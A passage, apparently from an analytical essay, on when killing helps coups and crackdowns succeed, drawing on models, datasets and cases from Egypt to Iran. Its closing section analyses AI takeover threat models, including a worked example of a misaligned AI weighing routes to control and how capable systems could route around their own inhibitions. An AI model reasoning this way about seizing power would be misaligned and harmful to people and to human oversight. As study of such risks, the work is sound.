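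Singh's critics accept much of this but question how widely it applies. Orbach (2017), in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*, objects that seven of the eight detailed cases come from one country and that starting in 1950 leaves out the coups of interwar Europe and Japan. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* points to a 1967 coup attempt in Ghana in which the plotters controlled the broadcasts but loyal middle-ranking officers still arrested them. Broadcasting may also be as much a result of strength as a cause of it, since an unpopular junta will find it harder to get into the studio or to be believed.

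Orbach's best counterexample is also a case in which killing did not bring success. In February 1936 junior officers led more than a thousand Japanese soldiers into central Tokyo and murdered several political and military leaders. The army's senior commanders were divided, and some undecided officers began to think the rebels would win. Then the emperor ordered the army to put down the rising, and it collapsed within days. Orbach takes this as proof that ideology matters, because nobody could defy a ruler they considered divine. But the collapse also fits coordination theory, because each officer knew the others would obey the emperor, so even one who secretly doubted his divinity had to expect the rebels to lose.

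Violence against one well-chosen person may change such expectations more than a massacre would. The German officers who tried to overthrow Hitler in July 1944 assumed that their soldiers would not follow them while he was alive, and their support collapsed once the radio announced that he had survived. *If You'll Be My Bodyguard* (Matthews 2025) found that capturing the leader was correlated with success in coups from 1950 to 2017. The selection problem affects this finding too, because a ruler is easiest to capture when his guards have already given up.

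*Empirical Global Games of Regime Change* (Baker, Eltokhy and Guo, 2026) models the coordination problem in a form that can be fitted to data. Each potential participant has an imperfect private impression of the regime's strength. If the coup succeeds, those who joined gain b, and if it fails, they lose k. Joining is worthwhile only when the chance of success is above k/(b + k), so someone who would gain twice as much as he risks will join if the chance is above one in three. The regime falls if the share of people who join at least equals its strength, measured on the same scale.

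When everyone has very good information, the regime in the model falls if its strength is below b/(b + k), which is two-thirds in this case, and survives if it is above. A larger prize, b, raises that threshold, so a regime can fall even if it has lost no soldiers. Punishing failed plotters more harshly raises k and makes the regime safer, provided that people expect it to survive long enough to punish them.

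The data cover about 130 countries from 1950 to 2021. Coup attempts took place in 839 country-years and succeeded in 376 of them, or 45 per cent. Attempts with broad participation succeeded 71 times out of 82, and those with neither broad nor narrow participation succeeded 305 times out of 559. None of the 198 that the dataset labels conspiracies succeeded, but that label may go to plots that never got under way. Coups with more participants clearly succeed more often, but this proves little. In the model, people join when they think the regime is weak, so a large following is partly a sign that the coup was going to succeed.

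The same study also found that rulers who had taken more precautions against coups had weaker regimes. Baker and colleagues suggest that this reflects selection, because frightened governments take more precautions, much as sick people take more medicine.

### What a steady success rate hides

About half of coup attempts fail, whichever dataset one uses. Timoneda reports the same proportion in a separate dataset that begins in 1946. Attempts have become rarer in recent decades, but the success rate has hardly changed.

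Capozza (2026) argues in *When Coups Win*, using a model without data, that plotters wait and strike as soon as their chance of success justifies the risk of execution. If they value power about as much as they fear execution, they will strike when that chance reaches one-half, and about half of all coups will succeed. On this account, many comparisons of success rates are flawed because the rate measures how much risk plotters will accept and nothing about the regimes they attack.

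Suppose plotters become more ruthless and this raises every plot's chance of success. More plots would become worth attempting, so there would be more coups, but each would still start at even odds and the success rate would not change. An advantage from ruthlessness would therefore show up in the number of coups, where nobody has looked for it. Real plotters cannot time their coups to start at exactly even odds, but the stable success rate suggests that they do something similar.

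Capozza also argues that a reputation for savagery helps a junta attract support, but only up to a point. The losers of a coup can expect a purge, which frightens undecided officers into joining the likely winner early. If the junta is too savage, officers worry about what it will do to its own members, and joining it no longer looks safer than opposing it. A ruler can also use so much terror that nobody tries to overthrow him, but by then he has ruined the state so badly that it isn't worth seizing.

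In the model, selective and indiscriminate terror give a ruler's officers different incentives. If he kills only those who plot against him, they can stay alive by being loyal, but if he kills at random, loyalty does not protect them and they may as well plot. The triumvirs' lists were selective, since most Romans could tell from them that they were safe. Capozza has no data, however, and so cannot say how much savagery is too much.

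### Security forces that watch one another

In a 2018 article on repression, Tiberiu Dragu and Yonatan Lupu applied similar reasoning to refusal to fire. They looked at what they call the endgame, when a ruler can stay in power only if his security forces obey. Each member of these forces has to guess what the rest will do. If most of them shoot, the ruler will probably stay in power and punish anyone who refused. If most refuse, he will probably fall, and those who shot may face trial or revenge.

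Some invented numbers illustrate the mechanism. Suppose a policeman loses 10 if he refuses to fire and the ruler survives, and 5 if he fires and the ruler falls. If he has no scruples, he will fire when he thinks the ruler has more than about a 33 per cent chance of surviving. If he is horrified by killing and so loses another 2 whenever he fires, that threshold rises to about 47 per cent. If his horror makes him lose more than 10, he will refuse even when he is certain that the ruler will survive and punish him.

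Suppose everyone puts the ruler's chances at 40 per cent. The men without scruples are ready to fire, but those with moderate scruples refuse, which weakens the ruler. If his chances drop below one-third, the men without scruples will refuse too. In this way, a minority with scruples can decide what everyone does. But if everyone had started by putting the ruler's chances at 60 per cent, both groups would have fired, and the minority's scruples would have had no effect.

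This may be what happened in Petrograd in February 1917, when the mutineers of the Volynsky regiment went from barracks to barracks so that they would not be alone. The same mechanism gives rulers a reason to stop soldiers from finding out what other soldiers think. Because the theory is not drawn from a sample of cases, it avoids sampling bias, but it also cannot be used to estimate how often scruples decide the outcome. It does show that one shared expectation can produce both defections and defeat, which makes it hard to say that either caused the other.

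### Violent and nonviolent campaigns

*Why Civil Resistance Works* (Stephan and Chenoweth, 2008) is the best-known test of Sharp's idea that repression backfires on rulers. It covers 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006, most of which aimed to bring down a regime, expel a foreign occupier or secede. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53 per cent of the time and violent ones 26 per cent. A campaign counted as a success if it reached its stated goal within two years of ending and had a discernible effect on the outcome.

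Among campaigns that governments met with force, nonviolent ones were more than six times as likely as violent ones to succeed fully. This estimate comes from a regression that held constant how democratic the government was, how long the campaign lasted and whether it took place during the Cold War. Large-scale defections by the security forces more than quadrupled a campaign's chances of success.

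Every campaign in this comparison had faced a crackdown, so the sixfold gap shows that nonviolent movements survive repression better than armed ones do. It cannot show whether a government that fires on a peaceful crowd does worse than one that holds back, which is the question a ruler faces. The figures are still often taken to mean that shooting peaceful demonstrators backfires. Stephan and Chenoweth themselves predicted that a regime's violence would make nonviolent campaigns more likely to succeed, and said the gap supported that prediction.

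The study predicted, in line with Sharp's argument, that soldiers would be more likely to defect when facing unarmed people. But nonviolent methods had no significant effect on defections, even though both nonviolence and defections were associated with success.

The selection problem arises in several ways. A movement that expects soldiers to hold back has good reason to stay peaceful, while one that expects a massacre may take up arms or never form. The dataset counts a campaign as violent if it used a significant amount of violence, so a movement that began peacefully but took up arms in response to a ruthless government could be classified as violent. The study also omits campaigns that were crushed in their infancy, which it describes as its major limitation.

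For every 100 recorded nonviolent campaigns, 53 succeeded. If the record left out 50 failures, the true success rate would be 35 per cent, still above the 26 per cent for violent campaigns. Closing the gap would take more than 100 missing failures, or at least one for every recorded campaign. That many could be missing, since many protests end with a few arrests and a shooting nobody writes about. But small armed revolts are missing as well, because the main source for the violent campaigns left out conflicts with fewer than 1,000 battle deaths.

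*Explaining political jiu-jitsu* (Sutton, Butcher and Svensson, 2014) confirmed that the earlier dataset suffers from a selection effect. It reduced the problem by starting from records of extreme government violence against unarmed protests from 1989 to 2011, whether or not the protests belonged to a known campaign. Repression was more likely to bring out larger crowds and cause defections when the protesters already had an organisation. Within established campaigns, having their own media, whether print, broadcast or online, made larger crowds and an international reaction more likely.

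This is better evidence about backlash because it includes massacres that did not provoke any. Survivors need a way to tell others what happened and somewhere to direct them, which an organisation can provide. But a movement that has managed to build an organisation may already have been popular and strong before anyone fired. Bramsen also argues, in a study of the Arab uprisings reviewed in Waging Nonviolence's *What explains success or failure in the Arab Spring?* (2018), that earlier organisation, discipline and defections do not account for differences between those uprisings or for changes in the course of a single one. A movement's organisation changes little in a month, so it cannot easily explain why repression backfires one month and works the next.

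Critics also doubt that protesters have to be peaceful for repression to backfire. Bjork-James compared 48 protest events in Bolivia between 1982 and 2019 in which several people died. After the state killed people, movements that used forceful tactics short of armed violence also won concessions, and sometimes a president's resignation. By contrast, *Pillars of Protest*, a research review for the Norwegian aid agency Norad, concludes that organised armed violence lowers an otherwise nonviolent movement's chances of success.

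Nonviolent campaigns have also become less successful since the original study. In a 2020 article in the Journal of Democracy, Chenoweth put their success rate at 65 per cent in the 1990s and below 34 per cent after 2010, when armed campaigns succeeded about 8 per cent of the time. She blames smaller crowds, too much reliance on marches compared with strikes, and governments that have learned how to divide and discredit their opponents. By her figures, average peak participation fell from 2.7 per cent of the population in the 1990s to 1.3 per cent. The lower success rate does not show that rulers gained by becoming more willing to kill, since several of the government methods she describes are ways of avoiding a massacre. It does show that success rates change over time, so the original study's figure of 53 per cent does not hold for every period.

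### Shelled villages and bombed hamlets

Stathis Kalyvas's *The Logic of Violence in Civil War* (2006) distinguishes between selective violence, in which an army kills people for what they have done, and indiscriminate violence, in which it kills them for where they live. Selective violence deters people from helping the enemy because those who do not help are safe. In Kalyvas's theory, indiscriminate violence usually fails because obeying the army does not make people safe, while joining the rebels might. It can still succeed if the rebels are too weak to protect anyone.

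An army needs information to kill selectively, and most of that information comes from civilians who denounce their neighbours. Civilians will do that only where the army can protect them from revenge, so armies tend to kill indiscriminately in places they do not control. The selection problem therefore applies here too, because areas that support the rebels after being bombed may have supported them already.

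Lyall (2009) found an unusual way round this problem in Chechnya, a republic in southern Russia where the army was fighting separatists. Between 2000 and 2005, Russian gunners shelled villages under a practice called harassment and interdiction, which Siroky and Dzutsati describe as barrages of varying length on random days, fired without evidence of enemy movement. Good Authority's *Hangover treatments* quotes Lyall's finding that drunken soldiers accounted for 29 per cent of the shelling from Russia's main base.

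If villages were shelled at random, any later difference between a shelled village and a similar one that escaped should be due to the shelling. Lyall matched such pairs and found that the shelled villages had 24 per cent fewer insurgent attacks afterwards. This contradicted most earlier research, which held that indiscriminate violence drives survivors to side with the rebels.

A writer at Duck of Minerva, a blog on international politics, doubts that shelling of this kind is ever random, since an army has to decide which areas to harass. *Random or Retributive?* (2016) raises a larger doubt about what the fall in attacks means. It accepts that shelling briefly reduced attacks in the targeted places, but denies that this makes shelling effective. Fighters may move to the next valley or wait until next year. Lyall's result is still strong evidence for the narrower claim that killing civilians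 does not automatically lead to more attacks from the place where they died.

Matthew Kocher, Thomas Pepinsky and Kalyvas reached the opposite conclusion about Vietnam in a 2011 article. The American military regularly rated how much control the South Vietnamese government or the communist Viet Cong had over each hamlet. The three researchers compared ratings from before and after air raids in 1969 and found that bombing shifted control of hamlets towards the Viet Cong. Because hamlets were not bombed at random, they matched similar hamlets and also used instrumental variables, which try to isolate the part of the bombing that did not depend on how a hamlet was already changing.

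Melissa Dell and Pablo Querubín later studied bombing in the same war. American planners chose targets partly by a score that a computer calculated and rounded. Two hamlets with almost identical security could therefore fall on opposite sides of a rounding cut-off, and one would be bombed more. In their 2018 study, Dell and Querubín found that bombing increased the communists' military and political activity and weakened local government. Of all the findings on backlash, this one is the best protected against the selection problem, because a rounding rule separated the hamlets.

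The studies of Chechnya and Vietnam disagree less than their headline findings suggest. Lyall counted attacks, while Kocher and his colleagues measured control, and more rebel control does not always mean more attacks, because rebels who fully control a village have nobody there to attack. The Viet Cong could also offer bombed peasants some protection and a government of its own, while the Chechen fighters of the early 2000s were hiding from a much stronger army. Kalyvas's theory allows for both results, but it would be more convincing if he had specified in advance how weak rebels must be before terror works on the civilians around them.

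Comparisons of whole wars are less reliable. The Dupuy Institute's *Is Your Washroom Breeding Bolsheviks?* (2015) tentatively concludes that brutality favours insurgents once more than 9 civilians per 100,000 die each year. If brutality made no difference, chance would produce a pattern this strong about 11 per cent of the time, or about 6 per cent with unclear cases left out. Strong insurgencies also last longer and provoke more killing, so the deaths may result from the rebels' strength.

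Yuri Zhukov suggests that the effect reverses as the killing increases. Inkstick's *A Desert Called Peace Part II* describes his study, which used more than 35,000 incidents of government violence and 9,000 of rebel violence in Chechnya between 2000 and 2012, and then checked the pattern in 71 other countries. Governments did worst when they used enough violence to anger the population but too little to stop the rebels from fighting back. Much heavier repression could suppress the rebellion. This would help explain why Louis-Philippe fell after one volley while Louis-Napoléon survived a bigger massacre. But a government usually needs a large, obedient army to kill on that scale, and a government with such an army was likely to win anyway. If a government attempts this with soldiers who may desert, it could lose them before the repression is heavy enough to work.

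## Seizures of power and crackdowns from 2011 to 2026

In early 2011 six Arab rulers faced huge, mostly peaceful protests and had to find out whether their soldiers would fire on the crowds. The armies of Syria and Bahrain killed protesters to protect their rulers, those of Egypt and Tunisia held back, and those of Libya and Yemen split. Bou Nassif, in *Endgames*, points out that the protests were alike in size, aims and social make-up, so he looks for the explanation inside the armies.

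### Why some armies fired in 2011

Egypt's army took up positions in Cairo on 28 January, after the police had lost control of the streets. Three days later it announced that it would not use force against the people, and on 11 February President Hosni Mubarak resigned. An official inquiry counted at least 846 dead, most of them killed by the police. As in Tunisia, it is doubtful that anyone ordered the army to shoot. Its commander, Mohamed Hussein Tantawi, later said that nobody had asked it to.

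In Bahrain, about 35 people died in the spring of 2011 as troops and police broke up the protests. By December, the United Nations estimated that more than 5,000 people had been killed in Syria.

Dictators usually have more to fear from their officers than from crowds, and Bou Nassif cites research showing that only about a fifth of deposed autocrats escape exile, prison or death. He argues that the precautions dictators take against coups also shape how soldiers respond to crowds. A ruler who fills the officer corps with his own sect or ethnic group gives officers of every rank a reason to defend him. He has a weaker hold if he buys only the generals, because the captains and lieutenants who have to lead the shooting get none of the money. If he builds up the police as a rival to the army, the officers unite in resenting the police and have little reason to rescue the police or him.

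Bashar al-Assad of Syria belonged to the Alawite religious minority, which made up little more than a tenth of the population but whose members commanded most of his best units. Bahrain's Sunni monarchy kept the Shia majority almost entirely out of its army. Mubarak and Ben Ali relied on their police instead, and Mubarak also let his generals grow rich.

The theory fits these four countries well, but the cases are loosely classified. In *Arab Militaries*, Springborg describes the Libyan and Syrian armies as largely loyal despite widespread defections, while *Mutiny and nonviolence in the Arab Spring* treats Syria's army as having split. This makes the theory easier to confirm, because the same army can count as either loyal or divided.

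*Mutiny and nonviolence in the Arab Spring* also gives foreign states a larger role, because soldiers judge a regime's strength partly by whether outsiders support the opposition or send the ruler troops. Saudi Arabia sent about 1,000 soldiers into Bahrain in March 2011, two days before the government cleared the main protest camp. Bahraini soldiers therefore had two reasons to obey, and it is hard to say which mattered more.

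### Syria until December 2024

Most of Syria's conscripts came from the Sunni majority, and tens of thousands deserted. Assad kept doubtful units in barracks and fought with the ones he trusted, such as the Fourth Division, which his brother effectively ran. These forces could hold Damascus but not the whole country, because the deserters and other rebels had weapons and could get supplies across the Turkish border. Iran and the Lebanese militia Hezbollah sent fighters to help Assad, and the Russian air force joined in September 2015. In his 2020 introduction, Bou Nassif described Assad as "firmly ensconced in Damascus".

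On 27 November 2024, rebels led by Hayat Tahrir al-Sham, an Islamist group, attacked from the north-west. They took Aleppo within days and Damascus on 8 December, and Assad fled to Russia. His soldiers abandoned tanks on the roads and changed into civilian clothes. Around a thousand people died in the offensive, after a war that had killed roughly half a million.

These soldiers had shelled Syrian cities for years, so a sudden horror of killing is an unlikely explanation. Their pay had become almost worthless. Israel had just badly damaged Hezbollah, and Russia was busy in Ukraine. Once Aleppo fell, each soldier could expect the others to run. The rebels also promised safety to those who surrendered, which made running less dangerous, much as Caesar's pardons had. (In March 2025 forces linked to the new government and their allies took part in massacres of Alawites, in which about 1,400 people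 died.)

Bou Nassif observes that a ruler who relies on one group alienates the others and so comes to depend on that group even more. This helps explain why Assad could not rebuild his army. By 2024 the Alawites had lost a large share of their young men, and Assad had nobody else to turn to.

### Cairo, August 2013

In June 2012 Egyptians elected Mohamed Morsi of the Muslim Brotherhood, an Islamist movement, as president. A year later, after enormous protests against him, the defence minister, Abdel Fattah al-Sisi, removed him in a coup. Morsi's supporters camped in two squares in greater Cairo, and on 14 August police backed by the army cleared both. Human Rights Watch documented at least 817 deaths at the larger camp, around the Rabaa al-Adawiya mosque, and thought the total probably exceeded 1,000. Egypt's official human rights council counted 632, including eight policemen.

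Crowds attacked churches and police stations in revenge, but no general uprising followed. The government banned the Brotherhood and jailed its leaders. Sisi became president in 2014, and in December 2023 he won a third term, which runs until 2030.

This was the army that had held back in 2011, with much the same officers and recruits, so the way Egypt's rulers had built it cannot explain the change. Its interests had changed, because in 2011 the generals could protect their position by letting Mubarak go, whereas in 2013 they risked prison if Morsi came back. Soldiers had killed about two dozen mostly Christian demonstrators in Cairo in October 2011, so a settled aversion to shooting Egyptians is unlikely to have restrained them that January.

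Sisi had support that Mubarak had lacked. Many Egyptians who had marched against Mubarak wanted the Brotherhood crushed, and within about a week of the coup Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Kuwait promised $12 billion. Rabaa fits poorly with the finding that massacres backfire when the victims already have an organisation, because the Brotherhood had one of the largest in the Arab world. But the police had arrested many of its leaders and shut its television channel before the massacre. An insurgency grew only in the Sinai peninsula, where jihadists already had arms and desert to hide in. The insurgents killed hundreds of soldiers and policemen but never threatened the capital.

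### Myanmar since February 2021

In 1988 Myanmar's army killed perhaps 3,000 people while suppressing mass protests, and it went on to rule for more than two decades. On 1 February 2021 it arrested Aung San Suu Kyi, whose party had won an election three months earlier, and took power again. Doctors, teachers, bank clerks and railway workers went on strike, and crowds protested in the cities. Soldiers regularly shot at protesters from the end of February, and they killed more than 100 people on 27 March.

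By the summer, the shooting had driven most protesters off the city streets, but many left for the borderlands, where armies of ethnic minorities had fought the state for decades. Some of these armies trained and equipped the protesters. Students had also fled there in 1988, without endangering the regime. This time, villages in the central plains, where the army had traditionally recruited, took up arms as well.

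In October 2023 an alliance of ethnic armies began an offensive that captured much of north-eastern Myanmar, including a regional military headquarters. The junta responded with conscription and air strikes, and in 2025 it won back some ground with Chinese diplomatic help. Thousands of soldiers had deserted, but no large unit had changed sides, and at the end of 2025 the army still held the capital and the biggest cities. The junta then held elections in stages, only in areas it could control and without Aung San Suu Kyi's party. By late 2025 the Assistance Association for Political Prisoners, a Burmese monitoring group, had counted more than 7,000 civilians and activists killed by the junta. Estimates that include combatants are in the tens of thousands.

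### Seoul, December 2024

On the evening of 3 December 2024, Yoon Suk Yeol, the elected president of South Korea, declared martial law on television and banned all political activity. He said the opposition, which controlled parliament, was paralysing the state and helping North Korea. This was a self-coup against a parliament that had only a few guards.

Special forces landed by helicopter and broke into the parliament building. Office staff held them off with furniture and fire extinguishers while legislators climbed the fence to get in. At about one in the morning, the 190 members present, out of 300, voted unanimously to end martial law, as the constitution allowed. Nobody died, and the troops left after the vote. Yoon agreed to lift martial law before dawn, about six hours after his broadcast.

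Accounts of Yoon's orders to two commanders suggest that he demanded more force than the soldiers used. Kwak Jong-keun, who led the special forces, testified that Yoon telephoned him and told him to break down the doors and drag the legislators out. Prosecutors said that Yoon told the head of the capital's defence command to get in even if his men had to shoot. Yoon denied giving such orders, and officers facing trial had reason to blame him. But a colonel in the capital's defence command testified that he had told reinforcements to stop at a bridge instead of going on to parliament, which was a way of refusing without saying so. The Constitutional Court, which removed Yoon from office in April 2025, said that parliament was able to vote partly because the soldiers carried out their orders half-heartedly. In February 2026 a court sentenced Yoon to life imprisonment for leading an insurrection.

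In May 1980 South Korean paratroopers killed at least 160 civilians in Gwangju. General Chun Doo-hwan had seized power, and the killings helped him keep it until 1988. In 1996 a court sentenced him to death, but a higher court reduced the sentence to life in prison, and he later received a pardon. Every officer in Seoul in 2024 had grown up with that history. They may have held back because they thought it wrong to shoot legislators or because they expected to stand trial for it, and their conduct doesn't show which.

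Yoon had also prepared badly. Unlike Louis-Napoléon in 1851, he announced his plan before his troops were in place, and the leader of his own party opposed him within minutes. A few shots might have prevented the vote, but he would then have needed an army willing to keep shooting, and there is little sign that he had one.

### Antananarivo, October 2025

On 25 September 2025 young people in Madagascar began protesting against power and water cuts, and soon demanded that President Andry Rajoelina resign. The UN human rights office reported that at least 22 people died in the first days, some killed by the security forces and others in looting. The government disputed the figure.

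On 11 October CAPSAT, an army unit outside the capital, joined the demonstrators. Its leader, Colonel Michael Randrianirina, declared that his men would "refuse orders to shoot", according to The Standard's *The Madagascar colonel who sent the president fleeing and took power* (2025). International IDEA's *Madagascar* (2025) gives the unit's full name as the Army Corps of Personnel and Administrative and Technical Services. It had unusual influence for an administrative and technical corps. In 2009 it had mutinied in support of Rajoelina, weeks after the previous president's guards shot dead about 30 protesters.

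The soldiers' appeal gave the rest of the army more than one reason to disobey. Al Jazeera's *Madagascar army unit claims control as president alleges power grab* (2025) quotes men who were ashamed of having carried out illegal orders instead of protecting the population, and who complained that their superiors "will not take care of our families if we die". They told other soldiers to point their weapons at anyone who ordered them to fire on comrades. CAPSAT would not shoot civilians but was prepared to shoot officers, and this threat probably deterred loyal units more than its scruples did. A CAPSAT general said that the gendarmerie, a militarised police force, had killed one of the unit's soldiers.

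Rajoelina fled that weekend. On 14 October parliament impeached him for deserting his post, and Randrianirina announced that the army had taken power. Ahram Online's *Madagascar army installs new chief, president denounces power grab* records that Randrianirina had said two days earlier that joining the protest "wasn't a coup d'etat". He became president that week and promised elections within two years. In February 2026, Africa Defense Forum's *Madagascar faces uncertain future under military rule* still described a military government.

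Soldiers who desert a ruler sometimes take his place. Kingma Neu (2021) studied when this happens, using civil resistance campaigns against authoritarian governments from 1950 to 2011. Coups were more likely where a ruler had come to power with the army's help and later replaced his military backers with a civilian party. Where the ruler had personally filled the security services with loyalists, those services could block a coup, and soldiers were more likely to defect without seizing power. Rajoelina roughly matches the first pattern, since CAPSAT had put him in office and he later won elections at the head of a civilian movement. The protesters removed the president, but the officers' refusal to fire also gave those officers a popular reason to take over.

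### Iran, January 2026

Shopkeepers in Tehran went on strike on 28 December 2025 as the currency collapsed. The protests spread to all 31 provinces and more than 200 cities, according to the Center for Human Rights in Iran's *UN* (2026), which summarises a UN fact-finding mission. Many people now wanted to overthrow the Islamic Republic. Donald Trump had said that American forces were ready to rescue protesters if the government killed them. *The 48 Hours When Iran's Future Hung in the Balance*, a Wall Street Journal investigation reprinted by Hindustan Times, reports that protesters encouraged by his statement attacked police stations, banks and government offices.

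On 8 January the authorities cut almost all telecommunications, and security forces opened fire in many cities at about the same time. *Situation of human rights in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (Sato, 2026), a report by the UN's special rapporteur, describes machine guns mounted on vehicles and rifle fire from rooftops. The near-total shutdown lasted about three weeks.

The government says that 3,117 people died. It calls 690 of them terrorists and blames terrorists for the other 2,427 deaths, so by its own account its forces killed only a few hundred people. The Jerusalem Post reported that an unnamed Iranian official, speaking before the government published that figure, had said at least 5,000 people died, including about 500 security personnel. Two exile groups have counted individual deaths. *Iran protest death toll exposed* (Vilches Arguello, 2026) reports that Iran Human Rights, based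 in Norway, had identified more than 4,200 victims by name by September 2026. HRANA, a news agency based in the United States, had confirmed 7,015 deaths by mid-February and was reviewing another 11,744. If all of those were confirmed, its total would be nearly 19,000.

Higher estimates rest on sources that outsiders cannot check. A surgeon in France with contacts in Iranian hospitals told Euronews (2026) that forensic facilities had recorded at least 22,000 deaths. Iran International, an opposition television channel, claimed more than 36,500, as Prothom Alo's *Rights group says confirmed Iran protest toll over 6,000* noted, and Trump has said over 40,000. The UN mission gave no total but had "strong grounds to believe" that the true number was significantly higher than the official one. HRANA's confirmed cases are the best minimum. The opposition's inflated toll for Black Friday in 1978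 is a reason to treat the highest figures with caution, although in 2026 careful counting produced a higher total than the government's.

The killing largely worked in the seven weeks before 28 February, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran. Its effect after that date cannot be judged. Of the victims listed by Iran Human Rights with a known date of death, 91 per cent died on 8 and 9 January. The mass demonstrations, which had gone on for nearly two weeks, soon subsided. No large unit is known to have changed sides.

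Fear is only part of the explanation. Witnesses told Iran Human Rights that many of those who protested on 9 January did not know how many people had died the night before (Asharq Al-Awsat, *أكثر من 4200 قتيل في قمع احتجاجات يناير بإيران*). The blackout kept the news from frightening them, but it also kept it from angering people elsewhere and stopped protesters from coordinating. The forces that fired on protesters also differed from the Shah's conscripts. The Islamic Republic had created the Revolutionary Guards in 1979 because it did not trust the old army, and it recruited them for their commitment to the regime.

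After 28 February, the effects of the killing are hard to separate from those of the war. The first strikes killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and on 8 March a clerical assembly chose his son Mojtaba to succeed him. ABP Live's *Who Controls Iran After Khamenei?* reports that Mojtaba issued a written message on 26 November but had still not appeared in public. Hindustan Times' *Iran is functioning without a supreme leader*, an article from The Economist, says six men from the national security council make the main decisions. An essay from Foreign Affairs, translated in Minval Politika's *Foreign Affairs*, argues that the war united the regime but not the country behind it. So the massacre and the foreign attack both helped the regime survive to the end of 2026. The massacre may also have made the attack easier to justify, given Trump's threats, although the attack began in the middle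 of negotiations and had other causes.

The state kept using executions to discourage another uprising. By early October it had executed at least 33 people arrested over the protests, according to Shafaq News' *CHRI* (2026).

### When killing kept a government in power

All five governments in the table killed large numbers of protesters, or in Bahrain's case dozens.

| | Did the forces hold together? | Did opponents have arms and a refuge? | Main outside help | Result |
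|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Bahrain, 2011** | Yes | No | Saudi and Emirati forces | The monarchy kept power |
| **Syria, 2011** | The core units did | Yes | Iran, Hezbollah, later Russia | Civil war, then defeat in 2024 |
| **Egypt, 2013** | Yes | Only in Sinai | Money from the Gulf | Sisi consolidated his rule |
| **Myanmar, 2021** | Mostly | Yes | Russian and Chinese arms | Civil war, with the army still in the capital |
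| **Iran, 2026** | Yes, as far as is known | Few, mostly in border regions | No decisive help in January | The protests ended, and the regime survived a later war |

An army's cohesion seems to decide whether a government survives the first weeks. In Madagascar, President Rajoelina lost the support of a single influential unit and fell within days. But an army can be cohesive for one purpose and useless for another. Egypt's army, which was cohesive in 2013, had been useless to Mubarak in 2011. A ruler therefore cannot tell from his officers' sect or pay whether the army will hold together, and he may find out only by ordering it to fire.

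Egypt and Myanmar differ most in what the survivors could do. Both armies obeyed orders and killed hundreds of people within a few months of a coup. Myanmar's protesters could reach hills outside the army's control, where others could train them. Egypt's crowded Nile valley has no such refuge, and the Brotherhood members who escaped to Turkey and Qatar could broadcast from there but not fight.

Outside backing matters more the longer a conflict lasts. Iran's rulers did not need a foreign army to clear the streets in January, but Assad could not have fought for thirteen years without his allies. His soldiers' loyalty depended partly on that help, so when the help weakened, he lost their loyalty too.

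Speed may help the side that kills, because it leaves opponents little time to organise and soldiers little time to have doubts. The worst killing took one day in Egypt and two in Iran, while the shooting in Syria and Myanmar went on for months. But governments with obedient forces and unarmed opponents can finish quickly, so speed may be a result of those advantages rather than a separate advantage.

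Whether killing appears to have saved a ruler also depends on when one judges. In 2020 it appeared to have saved Assad, but he fell in 2024. Iran's crackdown is less than a year old, and the country's economy, whose troubles started the protests, is weaker than before the war.

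## Whether lacking moral restraint would help a misaligned AI

Every government that survived mass protests between 2011 and 2026 by killing protesters needed people willing to shoot them. A misaligned AI might command machines instead, and it might have no aversion to killing. Writers on AI risk have argued at length about whether such a system could take power, but much less about whether ruthlessness would help it. Much of the comparison with human usurpers must therefore be inference.

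### The conquistadors as a precedent

Kokotajlo (2020), in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, argued that an AI would not need godlike technology to take over the world, because small groups of Europeans had conquered huge regions with only modest advantages. Besides the Spanish conquests, he cited Afonso de Albuquerque, a Portuguese commander who seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean. Afonso usually had about a thousand European soldiers. Some of his enemies had more cannon than he did, and neither plague nor civil war had weakened them.

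Kokotajlo credits these victories to better technology combined with strategic and diplomatic skill, which he thinks the Europeans had gained from earlier conquests. He doubts that weapons alone were enough, and does not believe that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them all his equipment, trained them to use it and gone home. He writes that the Europeans knew when they could get away with breaking their word and "which outrages the locals would tolerate".

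Kokotajlo does not list ruthlessness as a cause, but much of the skill he describes would have been unusable by a commander who refused to kidnap his host or betray an ally. Ruthlessness without that skill could be disastrous, as Alvarado showed at Toxcatl.

Critics, including the AI writer Matthew Barnett, objected that disease explained the American conquests. Kokotajlo first limited his claim to times of "chaos & disruption", then withdrew the limit after reading three long histories. He reasoned that even if disease had cut the empires' strength by nine-tenths, they would still have vastly outnumbered the Spaniards. This accounts only for the loss of numbers, but in Peru disease also helped start the civil war, which damaged the empire's ability to act together.

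Afonso's victories are better evidence because disease did not help him. But he took ports rather than whole empires, had more support from home than Cortés or Pizarro, and failed to capture Aden in 1513. Kokotajlo denies that he picked only the successes, but other expeditions failed. Pánfilo de Narváez led about 300 men inland in Florida in 1528, and only four of them reached Mexico. The conquests show that a small and ruthless force can sometimes win, which is all Kokotajlo claims, but three victories cannot show how often such forces win.

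### Inhibitions and the number of routes to power

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024), in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, asked when an AI would choose to attempt a takeover. It would have to be able to make plans, carry them out and consider takeover as one of them. It would also have to care about some result in the world, over a period long enough for power to be useful. Even then, he argued, its choice would depend on five things:

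- how much it values its best peaceful option
- how much it would value being in control
- its inhibitions about what it would have to do to get there
- its chance of success
- how much it would mind trying and failing

An inhibition is an aversion to particular means, such as killing or lying, regardless of what they would achieve. Carlsmith compares it to wanting a bank's money but being unwilling to steal it. An AI without inhibitions is ruthless in the same sense as a general without scruples.

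An example with invented numbers shows how these factors interact. Suppose an AI values its best peaceful option at 60, control of the world at 100 and a failed attempt to take control at 0. It has three routes to control. If it has inhibitions, it values success less when the route requires something it is averse to doing.

| Route | Cost of inhibitions | Chance of success | Worth to an inhibited AI | Worth to a ruthless AI |
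|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Killing its opponents** | 60 | 80% | 32 | 80 |
| **Hacking the systems they rely on** | 30 | 70% | 49 | 70 |
| **Persuading people to hand over control** | 10 | 50% | 45 | 50 |

The inhibited AI stays peaceful because none of its routes is worth 60, while the ruthless AI attacks. If both become so capable that every route works 95 per cent of the time, persuasion is worth 85.5 to the inhibited AI. It then takes over too, and its inhibitions affect only how it does so.

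Carlsmith argues that the classic case for expecting AI takeover assumes an AI capable enough to win easily in many ways. Such an AI can look for a route that its inhibitions do not block, a problem known as the "nearest unblocked neighbor". It might kill in a way that does not fit its own internal definition of killing. Or it might be inhibited from killing people itself but not from designing another system that will.

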